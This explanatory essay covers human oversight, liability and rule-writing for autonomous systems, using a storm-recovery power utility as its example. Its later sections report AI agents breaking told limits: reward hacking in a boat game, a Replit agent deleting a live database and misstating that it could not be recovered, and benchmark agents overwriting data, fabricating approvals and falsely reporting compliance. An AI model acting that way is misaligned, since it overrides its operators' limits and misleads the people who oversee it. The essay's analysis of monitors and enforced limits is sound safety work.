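Governments have argued for more than a decade over who is responsible for weapons that act within preset limits. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik and colleagues, citing an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, read this as allowing a person to assess the surroundings and deploy a weapon that then operates by itself, which is close to human-in-command. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, reads the directive as mandating human involvement in every engagement, but the looser reading fits the wording better.

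The directive dates from 2012, and the Pentagon last reissued it in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum that ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The update was still pending in late July, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). The deadline passed in early September with no public report of a new version since, so the 2023 text is the latest known version.

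Congress may write some of the rules into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's draft that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and records of how a system selects targets, and would bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's draft asked for procedures to identify the people who authorise, supervise and terminate each use of force. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) notes that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate text was still the committee's version.

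International talks have moved more slowly. On 21 November 2026, the states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention decides by consensus, and the legal news service Jurist reports that the US and Russia were among those opposed. An expert group will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding.

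### Who answers after a failure

NATO's principles call for "clear human responsibility" for military AI, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. An investigator would still have to determine which person was responsible.

Suppose that at 3 a.m. the storm company's AI proposes putting current through a line. A duty officer approves, and a repairer working on the line is severely burned. A phone mast had failed, so the crew's last known position was 25 minutes old. The rules normally treat any position more than five minutes old as unknown and block the line. Earlier that night, the commander had raised this limit to 30 minutes to speed up the recovery, and the safety officer had signed off on the change. The engineer who wrote the limit had let people change it without alerting the duty officers. The provider had designed a screen that showed the line as clear without showing how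 old the crew's position was.

The provider is partly responsible because the screen made the output hard to interpret correctly. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim for a defect without proving negligence. The provider could answer that its manual set the maximum age at five minutes, which would be a fair argument if the manual was clear.

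The engineer's mistake was less obvious, and the employer will usually be liable for it. How responsibility is split between the engineer and the commander depends on whether the engineer recorded the reason for the five minutes, because without that record the commander could hardly know how much danger the change would add. The commander's share is large either way, because only the commander, of the four, knowingly accepted more danger in exchange for speed and had both the power and the time to choose otherwise.

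The duty officer had about a minute to decide, and the screen was misleading. Yet the officer's name is on the approval, so the officer is the easiest to blame. The company can correct for this by recording with each approval what the screen showed, which limits were in force and who had last changed them.

Official statements about responsibility tend not to go into this detail. Spain's AI supervisory agency, in a non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025), places final responsibility on people at both the provider and the deployer, without dividing it between them. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* placed responsibility for lawful use with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. The official left out the people who built the software, who can take responsibility even though the software can't.

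### Overseers as scapegoats

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the duty officer's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator often absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it, which protects the system and its makers. Elish's cases include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on the operators and pilots.

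A later case fits the pattern only partly. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. US accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about the inattention that automation causes. Elish's critics can fairly reply that the driver really was at fault, and that overseers who can never face blame may stop checking. Even so, the company had created the conditions for the lapse, and only the driver received a criminal penalty.

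Aviation's "just culture" is a reasonable middle course. Staff aren't punished for honest mistakes in line with their training and experience, but they are punished for gross negligence. The storm company could adopt the same rule for its duty officers and announce it before the storm. It would also get more reports of near misses.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green makes the more radical argument that the burden should move from individual overseers to institutions. Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the presence of an overseer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Green would have an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review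 the plan and reject it.

Human-in-command oversight partly achieves this, since a regulator could review the storm company's priorities and limits in the summer. But a regulator can't tell from a July review that a crew has moved to another line in January. Institutions also approve bad plans and spread blame so widely that nobody is held responsible, and Green's proposal has not been tested in a trial. The storm company should still have to provide the kind of evidence Green demands. If its officers each approve 60 switching operations an hour, the company should be able to show that they catch planted errors while working at that rate. If they can't, the company has set them up to take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

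### Who sets the outer limits

Suppliers also set limits, in their contracts and in their models. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, fell out over whether a supplier's limits can bind a government.

In January the Pentagon adopted a policy that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the US. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) covers the ultimatum the Pentagon issued in late February. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the Arms Control Association calls the Pentagon's actions in those weeks unprecedented coercion of a leading US technology firm. Hoodline (2026) reported that a federal judge temporarily blocked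 both the label and an order that had stopped agencies from using Anthropic's products.

Under NSPM-11, the June memorandum, a company needs federal approval to disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the government has in service, according to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026). Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, and Small Wars Journal notes that any waiver can last no more than a year. The memorandum includes a waiver for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which Modern Diplomacy says the National Security Agency was using.

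The first argument for public authority is accountability, since voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's managers. A military that buys from five suppliers also can't easily fight under five sets of private rules, and its commanders can't plan around a supplier's power to shut off a system remotely. Likewise, a utility's storm commander would not really be in command if the supplier could suspend the service over a contract dispute.

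Anthropic's side can reasonably answer that "lawful" sets a weak limit where the law is unfinished. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon writes and can rewrite, so the customer largely sets its own limit here. A supplier may also know more about its product's failings than any buyer. In a public statement that February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The objection to mass surveillance was instead about what a government should do to its citizens, and would stand even if the model worked perfectly.

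The two objections should be handled differently. When reliability is in question, the supplier should set the outer limit on use because it has the test results, and a buyer who wants to exceed that limit should have to produce better ones. EU law already goes some way toward this by requiring the provider to identify oversight measures before it sells a high-risk system. Legislatures and courts should decide which purposes are acceptable, and a supplier that dislikes their answer can decline the sale. Where the legislature hasn't acted, as with autonomous weapons now, a supplier's refusal may be the only outside check, but it is a poor substitute for a law because another supplier can take the contract.

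The no-disable rule is sensible for contract disputes but riskier for defects. Suppose the storm company's supplier discovers, halfway through the recovery, that its software sometimes misreads whether a switch is open. If the supplier shuts the system down remotely, 60 crews lose their dispatcher without warning. If it waits for permission to send a correction, somebody may touch a live line. The contract should require the supplier to phone the duty officer at once. The officer can stop any part of the system without asking anyone, so he or she can suspend the switching and leave the dispatching on.

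## Writing the goals and rules of engagement

Once these powers are assigned, the storm company's commander has to write down what the AI should achieve and which actions it may take to do so. "Restore power quickly and safely" is enough for a crew leader with twenty years' experience, who already knows that a hospital matters more than a car park. An AI may also put the hospital ahead of the car park, but the commander can't be sure which it will reconnect first when the hospital takes ten hours and a whole town takes two.

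### From intent to instructions

Armies had this problem long before AI, because officers lose touch with their commanders in battle. US Army orders therefore include the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the conditions that should hold when it is over. Subordinates whose orders no longer fit the situation can use the intent to work out what the commander would want. Overly detailed orders can be dangerous. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British force to disaster.

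Rules of engagement limit how soldiers may pursue the intent. Deveraux's *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026) proposes a checklist for autonomous weapons that a commander's staff would complete before each mission. It covers flight paths, the areas where the weapon may attack, and how long it may operate without human contact. The staff would also narrow the permitted targets for each phase of the operation and record why the mission calls for an autonomous weapon, for instance because radio links are unreliable. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* lists similar limits on area, type of target and time. It adds that no testing can predict every outcome, so commanders also need to know how a system is likely to fail.

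Deveraux prefers a list of forbidden actions to a list of permitted ones because it leaves commanders room to judge each mission. That makes sense for a trained officer, but a list of prohibitions given directly to an AI would allow everything that nobody thought to forbid. The storm company should instead list what the AI may do and refer everything else to a duty officer.

Civilian emergency services write similar documents. Under the Incident Command System, responders to a large incident write objectives for a fixed period, often 12 or 24 hours, and then write new ones. On large US wildfires, the agency in charge of the land gives the incoming incident commander a signed letter of delegation. The letter sets out the commander's authority, the agency's priorities and any constraints, such as keeping bulldozers out of a nature reserve.

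The storm company can use both traditions. The board can give the commander a letter of delegation before the season, and the commander can give the AI objectives that expire after a day. But civilian objectives tend to be brief because they assume that trained people will fill in the rest, so the permissions and conditions have to come from the military model. Devitt expects orders for machines to be longer than orders for people, with many more options and authorised paths. Detailed orders still go out of date, as Goose Green showed. The commander can reduce this problem by keeping the purpose short and stable and setting the detailed rules to expire early.

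The end state should be something a person can check. "Every building that can safely take power has had it for six hours without a new fault" is better than the vague "normal service", because the company can test it against its meters.

### Strict order or weighted trade-offs

Most organisations state their priorities as a ranking, with hospitals first and homes lower down. Suppose one hospital is running on a generator with fuel for 24 hours. Its power line crosses a flooded valley, and only the power company's specialist crew can repair it, in ten hours. The same crew could repair a damaged substation in two hours and restore power to 40,000 customers.

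| Repair order | Hospital reconnected after | 40,000 customers reconnected after | Customer-hours without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital first | 10 hours | 12 hours | 480,000 |
| Substation first | 12 hours | 2 hours | 80,000 |

Under a strict ranking, the AI must choose the hospital. The 40,000 customers wait an extra ten hours so that the hospital can stop using its generator two hours sooner, even though the generator has fuel for another 12 hours. A strict ranking never accepts even a small loss on a higher priority for a large gain on a lower one. Lower priorities matter only when the higher ones are satisfied or tied, which may not happen for days in a big storm.

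The alternative is to give each customer a weight and have the AI minimise the total weighted waiting time. Let a home count as 1 and the hospital as *W*. Repairing the hospital first gives a total of 10*W* + 480,000, and repairing the substation first gives 12*W* + 80,000. The AI would repair the hospital first only if *W* is above 200,000, so the hospital would have to count for more than all the customers the storm cut off.

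Suppose the commander sets *W* at 10,000. The AI then repairs the substation first, which is sensible. But it makes the same choice if the generator has fuel for only 11 hours, and the hospital then loses power an hour before the crew reconnects it. At this weight, the ten-hour hospital repair is worth 1,000 homes per hour of the crew's time, so any job that restores more than 1,000 homes an hour comes first. With enough such jobs, the hospital could wait for days. Raising the weight would protect this hospital, but it would also prioritise a hospital with a week's fuel.

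Another problem with weights is that somebody has to choose them. HCSS (2025), a Dutch security think tank, warns in a policy note that military decision tools may reduce judgements of proportionality to computation. The same could happen here. Nobody at the company has a good reason for choosing 10,000 over 5,000 or 50,000, yet the AI will calculate precisely from whichever number it gets. A ranking doesn't avoid this choice, since it in effect gives the hospital an infinite weight, but it is easy to explain and check.

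Both methods go wrong here because they treat the hospital's need as the same at every hour. The hospital needs to keep some power at all times. The commander can write this as a minimum, for example that no hospital may fall below four hours of backup power, and use weights for everything else. With 24 hours of fuel and a ten-hour repair, the crew must start by hour 10 (24 − 10 − 4), which leaves time for the substation. With 11 hours of fuel, the crew needed to start three hours ago, so it has to go to the hospital immediately, and a duty officer should be arranging a fuel delivery.

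The four-hour reserve also allows for repairs that take longer than estimated. But if the crew starts at hour 10 and the repair takes 15 hours, the hospital will be without power for an hour. A commander who expects repairs in floodwater to overrun by half should ask for a larger reserve.

Counting customers per crew-hour is unfair in a different way, because it always favours towns. A job that reconnects 500 homes in one crew-hour scores 100 times higher than one that reconnects 20 farms in four crew-hours, so giving the farms a slightly higher weight would hardly help. It is simpler to reserve a few crews for whoever has waited longest.

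### A short set of rules

The commander's rules for the first day might read as follows.

1. Purpose: keep people alive and unhurt while the network is down, and bring power back to as many as possible as soon as possible.
2. End state: every building that can safely take power has had it for six hours without a new fault.
3. Keep every site on the life-support list above four hours of backup power, and start repairs early enough to do so. If that is impossible, start the repair at once and call the duty officer. If two sites need the same crew, ask the duty officer.
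4. Subject to rule 3, give 55 crews the jobs that restore the most customers per crew-hour. Give the other five crews the jobs for customers who have waited longest.
5. Without asking, you may send crews and drones to any site on the attached map, and redirect a crew that has not yet started work.
6. You may switch off up to 200 customers for an expected 30 minutes so that a crew can work safely, if none of them is on the medical register. You may put current into a line that people might be touching only after a duty officer approves.
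7. Even with approval, never put current into a line where a crew is working, or where the crew's last known position is more than five minutes old. Never overrule a crew leader who calls a site unsafe.
8. Ask the duty officer before taking any action that these rules do not cover.
9. These rules run from 18:00 on Monday to 18:00 on Tuesday. Unless the commander signs new ones, return to your normal limits.

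Rule 3 takes strict precedence over rule 4, but only until each site has enough power in reserve. After that, weights determine the order of the remaining work. If two hospitals need the same crew, a person decides, because such cases are rare and serious.

The life-support list names places where people depend on electricity, and a duty officer phones each place every six hours. If a hospital moves its patients to a school, the school replaces the hospital on the list.

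The statement of purpose should help the AI interpret the other rules, but never entitle it to break one. Human officers may depart from an order when they see that it defeats the commander's intent. If an AI could do the same, its limits would bind it only when it agreed with them. When the AI finds that a rule conflicts with the purpose, it should follow the rule and tell the duty officer, who can stop the action at once and ask the commander for a change.

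### Authorising machines in advance

Devitt's advance control directive would put rules like these in a longer document that the commander signs before the machine leaves. One of Devitt's less controversial examples is a robot that searches a collapsed mine for survivors. Once it loses radio contact, nobody can approve its actions, so the rescuers must have authorised them all beforehand.

Devitt suggests nine kinds of content for the directive. It would describe the machine, the conditions in which it can work, the missions it may carry out and the law that applies. It would record the commander's goals and appetite for risk, and distinguish the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander authorised. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records investigators will need. The storm rules don't state the conditions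 in which the machine can work, which is a serious gap. The commander could add that the rules apply only while, say, at least 70% of the network's sensors are reporting.

A signature alone is weak evidence that a commander understood a directive. In medicine, a patient's advance directive carries more legal weight if the patient understood the options and discussed them repeatedly with doctors. Devitt argues that commanders, similarly, can't be morally responsible for a directive if they received only part of the relevant information. Commanders must also answer for what the machine fails to do. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should help a stranded boat nearby if doing so would reveal the vessel's position. A directive that covers only the vessel's mission doesn't settle that question.

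The medical comparison also counts against the idea. Devitt concedes that ample evidence shows advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change in unforeseen ways. Devitt replies that machines, unlike people, can be limited to a few functions and can't change their minds about the agreement. This is less reassuring for today's AI agents, which sometimes fail to follow written instructions, and it doesn't address changing conditions. The storm company is better protected by its directive's one-day limit.

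Others would build the commander's wishes into the software. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that a person who approves only the final strike comes in too late, because by then the AI has positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving few real options. The same could happen to a duty officer who approves switching a line after the AI has sent every available crew to that district.

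Their Breaking Defense article describes the proposal with an equation borrowed from signal processing, in effect S(*f*) = W(*f*) × A(*f*). A(*f*) is the AI's behaviour, sorted by how often it changes. Lasting aims such as the commander's intent have a low frequency, and quick reactions to local events have a high one. W(*f*) is a set of weights that keeps the slow part and turns the fast part up or down as conditions require. S(*f*) is the resulting behaviour. In the storm, this filter could stop the AI from redirecting a crew every few minutes as new damage reports arrive.

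The proposal comes from an opinion article that reports no test. The article doesn't explain the hard part, which is how to turn a sentence such as "keep every hospital above four hours of backup power" into a value of W(*f*). Speed of change is also a poor guide to what a commander wants, since an AI can neglect a hospital slowly and steadily. A weight only makes an action less likely, so it can't replace a ban. The article's more useful point is that if the settings shape every action, whoever chooses them is exercising command and should answer for them.

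Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that someone who sets a system's rules and then leaves it to run can still be in control, even if the system is a weapon that nobody can recall. One example is a weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration to find tanks. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A competent user knows this and sends it only where there is no farm or building work, or only at night. The user has then decided what it can hit, although the machine selects each target.

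Wood calls such a machine "will-extending" because it carries out what a person has already decided. With a "will-offloading" system, by contrast, people let the machine's recommendation replace their own judgement. By this standard, a duty officer who clicks "approve" sixty times an hour without thinking has less control than a commander who wrote careful rules beforehand and is asleep when the machine applies them.

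The argument depends on the user being competent and on the machine not learning new behaviour in the field. Even then, preset rules can make it clear who is responsible for an outcome without making the outcome good. In another of Wood's examples, someone sets an office thermostat in the morning and forgets that a visiting colleague will fall ill in the cold. Wood says the thermostat is still under that person's control, and that the person has simply failed a moral duty. That seems right, but it does not prevent the colleague from falling ill.

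### Judging before the facts are known

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that some judgements can't be made beforehand. Its main examples come from policing, where force must be necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to the threat. Police at a protest have to tell pushing and shoving from real violence, and someone in a gas mask may be making a political point. Human Rights Watch says nobody could program or train a weapon to evaluate every such variable, because situations change quickly and each is different. It also doubts that machines will ever match people at reading intentions.

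*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), leaves some room for judging in advance whether attacks are lawful. The laws of war require a person to judge whether an attack is lawful in its particular context. Before switching on an autonomous weapon, that person must be satisfied that every strike it could make will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits on targets, place, duration and scale. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict.

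The ICRC reasons that a person can authorise an attack in advance with much more confidence when the target's status is unlikely to change. A warship is a military target today and will almost certainly be one tomorrow, whereas a civilian lorry carrying soldiers to the front is a target only during that journey. An hour later, a similar lorry may be full of fleeing families.

The same test is useful for drafting the storm rules. The location of a broken line won't change before a crew arrives, so the AI can act on it without asking. Who is inside a hospital can change in an afternoon, so a duty officer checks every six hours. Rule 6 limits a judgement of proportion in the same way. Switching off 200 customers for half an hour is almost always justified to keep a crew safe, so the commander can approve it beforehand. Whether it is justified to switch off 5,000 for a day depends on the temperature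 and on who lives there, so under rule 8 a person must decide.

One reply to Human Rights Watch is that people on the spot often judge badly. Michael Santoro, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes soldiers who have been warned of a threat involving a white van. Most white vans are harmless, so the soldiers consider how a van moves, when it appears and how close it is to known dangers. Santoro argues that a model could use these cues too if they are systematic enough to guide a soldier, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue. If a situation is too novel for the model to judge correctly, the soldier would probably misjudge it too.

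Anyone who decides about vans will sometimes miss an attacker and sometimes harm civilians, and reducing one error increases the other. Santoro's strongest point is that how to balance the two is a matter of policy, which officials who can answer for it should settle beforehand. Otherwise each frightened soldier strikes a different balance. People would still watch the system for signs of general failure, but they wouldn't be expected to correct individual decisions.

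This argument is convincing about how to balance errors, but much less so about the facts of a case. Santoro rejects overrides by people who have no more information than the system, but people at the scene often have more. A crew leader can see a child beside a fallen cable that no sensor has detected. People also use cues they can't put into words, so whoever writes the rules may not know about some reliable cues. And consistency helps only if the rule is good, because an AI with a bad rule can repeat the same mistake a thousand times in an hour, while three tired officers will make different mistakes, some of which a colleague may catch.

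The two sides disagree less once deciding how much risk to accept for how much benefit is separated from establishing what is happening at the time. The commander can make the first decision in advance, and will probably make it better when calm than in the middle of a crisis. The AI can then apply that decision on its own if sensors can reliably establish what is happening, but a rule written beforehand is not enough when it takes a person to read the situation, as at the protest Human Rights Watch describes.

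### Signs of a badly written goal

An AI can score well on a badly chosen goal without doing what its designers wanted. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an AI their team had trained to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the AI steered in circles and hit the same three targets repeatedly, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It didn't finish the race, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

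The storm company could get a similar result from rule 4. If a hasty repair restores power to 2,000 customers but fails within the hour, the AI can reconnect the same customers five times and report 10,000 restorations. This is why the end state requires six hours without a new fault. The commander should also compare the AI's total with a figure the AI isn't trying to raise, such as how many homes still have power the next morning.

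Constant requests for clarification usually mean that the permissions are too narrow or too vague. If rule 8 sends the duty officers more requests than they can check, they should sort them by type. If they have approved nearly every request of one type, such as letting a crew take a longer route around a closed road, the commander can add that action to the permitted list, with the safety officer's signature because the change relaxes a limit. Somebody should check a sample of the approvals first, because officers who approve everything may have stopped reading the requests.

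Cases that the rules omit are harder to notice, because the AI may do nothing and leave no record. Suppose an inspection drone films a family stranded on a roof. Its task is to look for broken lines, so it flies on. Rule 8 doesn't help, because it applies only when the AI is evaluating an action that the rules don't cover, and the drone isn't evaluating whether to report the family. The commander needs to give the AI a separate duty to report anyone in danger. Before the season, the company can look for similar gaps by reviewing logs of past storms with its crew leaders and asking which rule would have made the AI act in each incident.

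## Setting safety limits and making them hold

Rule 7 forbids the power company's AI from energizing a line while a crew is working on it, but so far the rule exists only in the AI's instructions. If the AI misreads the rule, or decides that restoring power to a hospital matters more, its command will still reach the switch. Line workers have long used a simpler protection. Whoever works on a line padlocks its switch open and keeps the key, so the switch stays open whatever the AI decides.

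The sentence is a told limit, since the AI has read it and is supposed to follow it. The padlock is an enforced limit, because something outside the AI makes the forbidden action impossible. For remote commands, the company can use a gateway to much the same effect. A gateway is a small computer that sits between the AI and the equipment, checks each command, and passes or refuses it.

An AI agent can ignore a limit that it has only been told about. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was to change nothing without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It also told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but he then recovered it. Replit's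 chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. This separation is an enforced limit, and it would have protected the data even from an agent that ignored the freeze.

### How often agents break a told limit

One bad incident doesn't show how common the problem is. Several research groups have tried to measure it by giving AI agents a goal they can reach only by breaking a rule.

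In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 40 simulated jobs, each with a performance target. In one job, an AI had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a medical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualified. One model decided that the other 25 had "data entry errors" and overwrote their laboratory results. Grok 4.20 committed deliberate violations in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.5 in 21%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in none of its 80. Newer models weren't reliably better than their predecessors, as the rate rose in four model families and fell in five.

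The experiment closest to the storm company's position is *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invented seven organisations, with staff, documents and chat, and wrote 97 scenarios in which an agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule, for example by releasing a payment without a second signature. Whoever assigned the task had left, and the agent had nobody to ask. The researchers put the same rule either in the user's instruction or in an internal document that the task pointed to. In some runs they also told the agent not to stop until the job was done, and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped.

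| Where the agent found the rule | Broke it without pressure to finish | Broke it under pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

These are averages over 12 openly available models, which differed widely. When the rule was in a document and the agents were under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 90%. The agents had rarely overlooked the rule. In 98% of these violations, it had appeared in front of them before they first used a work tool. In a sample that another AI model reviewed, most had written it down.

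The storm company should therefore put all nine rules directly in the AI's instructions rather than refer it to a manual. It should also be wary of adding "don't stop until everyone has power", however natural that sounds in a storm. The most common way round a rule was to use an emergency option that the software offered for other situations. If the AI can operate an override, the limit depends only on the AI following its instructions, so its account should have no access to overrides and no permission to edit its own limits.

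The company also should not rely on the AI to report its own violations, so the gateway and the switches need to keep their own logs. In one run, a model recorded an approval that a finance chief had never given, and then presented it as fact. Another model falsely reported compliance in 12 of the 20 violations reviewed.

The newest proprietary models, which Lee and colleagues did not test, have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *BARC-Bench* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra stayed safe throughout on 96.4% of tasks with files but only 65.6% of tasks that involved communication. In half of its failures on explicit rules, it found the restriction and then violated it. In *ScopeBench* (2026), agents doing security tests had a goal outside their stated boundary, and they crossed that boundary in 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. Numerical limits are not necessarily easier to keep. *When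 Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) found that violation rates for such limits ranged from 2.7% for one model to 54.6% for another.

In some tests, safety limits held much better. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports 840 runs in which two versions of GPT-5.6 never used a forbidden tool. Clearer wording can also help. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a written ban on changing protected files stopped two of three models from changing them, but the third still did so in 13 of 100 cases.

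These percentages are not accident rates, because most of the experiments deliberately set the goal against the rule, and the storm company's AI can ask a duty officer when that happens. But a storm will produce such conflicts all night, and even a perfect test record doesn't rule out violations. If the 840 clean runs were independent, the true violation rate could still be as high as 0.36% (with 95% confidence). If 100 of the AI's 1,000 hourly actions run up against a limit, it would then break one about every three hours. That may be tolerable for limits on a crew's route, but not for limits that protect someone working on a line.

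*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) compared limits stated in an AI agent's instructions with limits enforced by software. An airline's agent had to get an explicit "yes" before it changed a booking, but the simulated customers first refused to give one, telling it to "just do it and stop asking". With the rule in its instructions, Claude Haiku 5.5 made a change without a yes in 29 of 128 runs, and gpt-4.1 did so in 13 of 50. Software then withheld the booking tools until the customer said yes, and the violations stopped.

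That zero was inevitable, as Sikaroudi points out, because the same test for "yes" controlled the tools and scored the result. The agent also completed about as many tasks as before, which is more informative. But the software checked only for the word "yes", so it would have accepted "yes, but not that one". When the customers were cooperative, neither version broke the rule, so a company that tests its AI only in calm conditions may conclude that it doesn't need enforcement.

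### Six kinds of limit

The commander can set limits on several different quantities, and each kind misses something. The figures below are illustrative.

| Kind | Example in the storm | What enforces it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Drones stay inside the mapped area | A controller on the drone | An error in the drone's position |
| Time | Permissions end at 18:00 on Tuesday | The gateway's clock | A job that is half finished at 18:00 |
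| Size | No switching action moves more than 5 MW | The gateway | Many small actions |
| Rate | No more than 20 MW in any ten minutes | The gateway | A slow build-up over hours |
| Running total | No more than 100 MW between reviews by a duty officer | A counter in the gateway | Two small actions that are dangerous only together |
| Forbidden state | No live line with a crew on it | A padlock, or an electronic lock on the switch | A crew whose position nobody knows |

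Limits on the size of each action are the easiest to write and give the most false comfort. Suppose the limit is 5 MW and the AI sends 40 switching actions of 5 MW each. Every action is within the limit, but together they move 200 MW, roughly what 200,000 homes use at one kilowatt each. This could overload a substation that could have handled any one of them. Human approval doesn't solve the problem if the officer also sees the actions one at a time.

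The rate limit spreads the same 200 MW over at least 90 minutes, which gives people time to notice. The limit on the running total stops the AI halfway. If the gateway counted in fixed ten-minute periods, the AI could move 20 MW at 13:59 and another 20 MW at 14:01, so the gateway has to check the ten minutes before each action. It should also count the power that customers actually draw, because heaters and refrigerators all start at once after a long outage, and a district that normally takes 5 MW may briefly take twice that.

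When a safety limit depends on a count, ordinary software should keep that count instead of the AI, because counting is trivial for software. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools under constraints, every model broke constraints in more than half of the cases. The resource limit they broke most often was the maximum number of tool calls.

In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) proposes keeping a running total of irreversible effects. Each action *a* gets an irreversibility score ι(*a*) from 0 (easily undone) to 1. The commander sets a budget *B*, and the AI must pause for a person's authorisation once ι(*a*₁) + ι(*a*₂) + … reaches *B*. A group of machines can also share a budget. In Sahoo's example, eight drones have individual budgets of 5 points but a shared limit of 25, so they can't all use their full allowance.

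Nobody has tested this proposal, and its weak point is the scoring. A hospital may have two supply lines. Disconnecting either one is harmless while the other is live, so each action gets a low score, but disconnecting both cuts off the hospital. Adding up the scores won't catch this, so the company also needs to define a hospital with no live line as a forbidden state.

### The limit that Knight Capital didn't connect

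Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because nothing enforced a limit on its total trading. The firm had missed one of its eight servers when it installed new trading software. The new software reused a setting that, on that server, started a program the firm had stopped using in 2003.

The old program split customers' orders into small ones and was supposed to stop once the customers' orders were filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted completed trades, without retesting the program, so it no longer stopped when it should. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, far too few for a limit on order size to catch.

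Knight did have a $2 million limit on the total position in the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but the firm hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. After 45 minutes, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell, an average pace at which the account would have passed its limit in less than a second.

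People couldn't have reacted that fast, and their eventual response made things worse. Engineers removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, so those servers started running the old program too. Before the market opened that morning, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

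Under a rule adopted in 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission already required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset credit or capital thresholds before they reach an exchange. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these systems. In 2013 the commission fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. The storm company should likewise identify, for each numerical limit in the commander's rules, which device will block a command that exceeds it.

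### Runtime assurance

A trading limit can block the next order, but a moving machine may be unable to stop in time once it reaches a boundary. Engineers deal with this through runtime assurance, in which a simple system supervises a complex one while it runs. It combines an independent monitor, a switching rule and a fallback that engineers have thoroughly verified.

1. The AI issues a command, such as a new heading for a drone.
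2. The monitor reads its own sensors and predicts where the drone will be after carrying out the command.
3. The switching rule checks whether the fallback could still keep the drone inside the boundary from that point.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the fallback takes over and brakes.
5. The AI gets control back only when the drone is safely inside the boundary again, or when a person releases it.

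This design is attractive because engineers have to verify only the three simple parts, not prove that the AI is safe. Those parts don't change when the supplier updates the AI. The US Air Force has used a system of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in the AI's place. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It has saved more than ten pilots.

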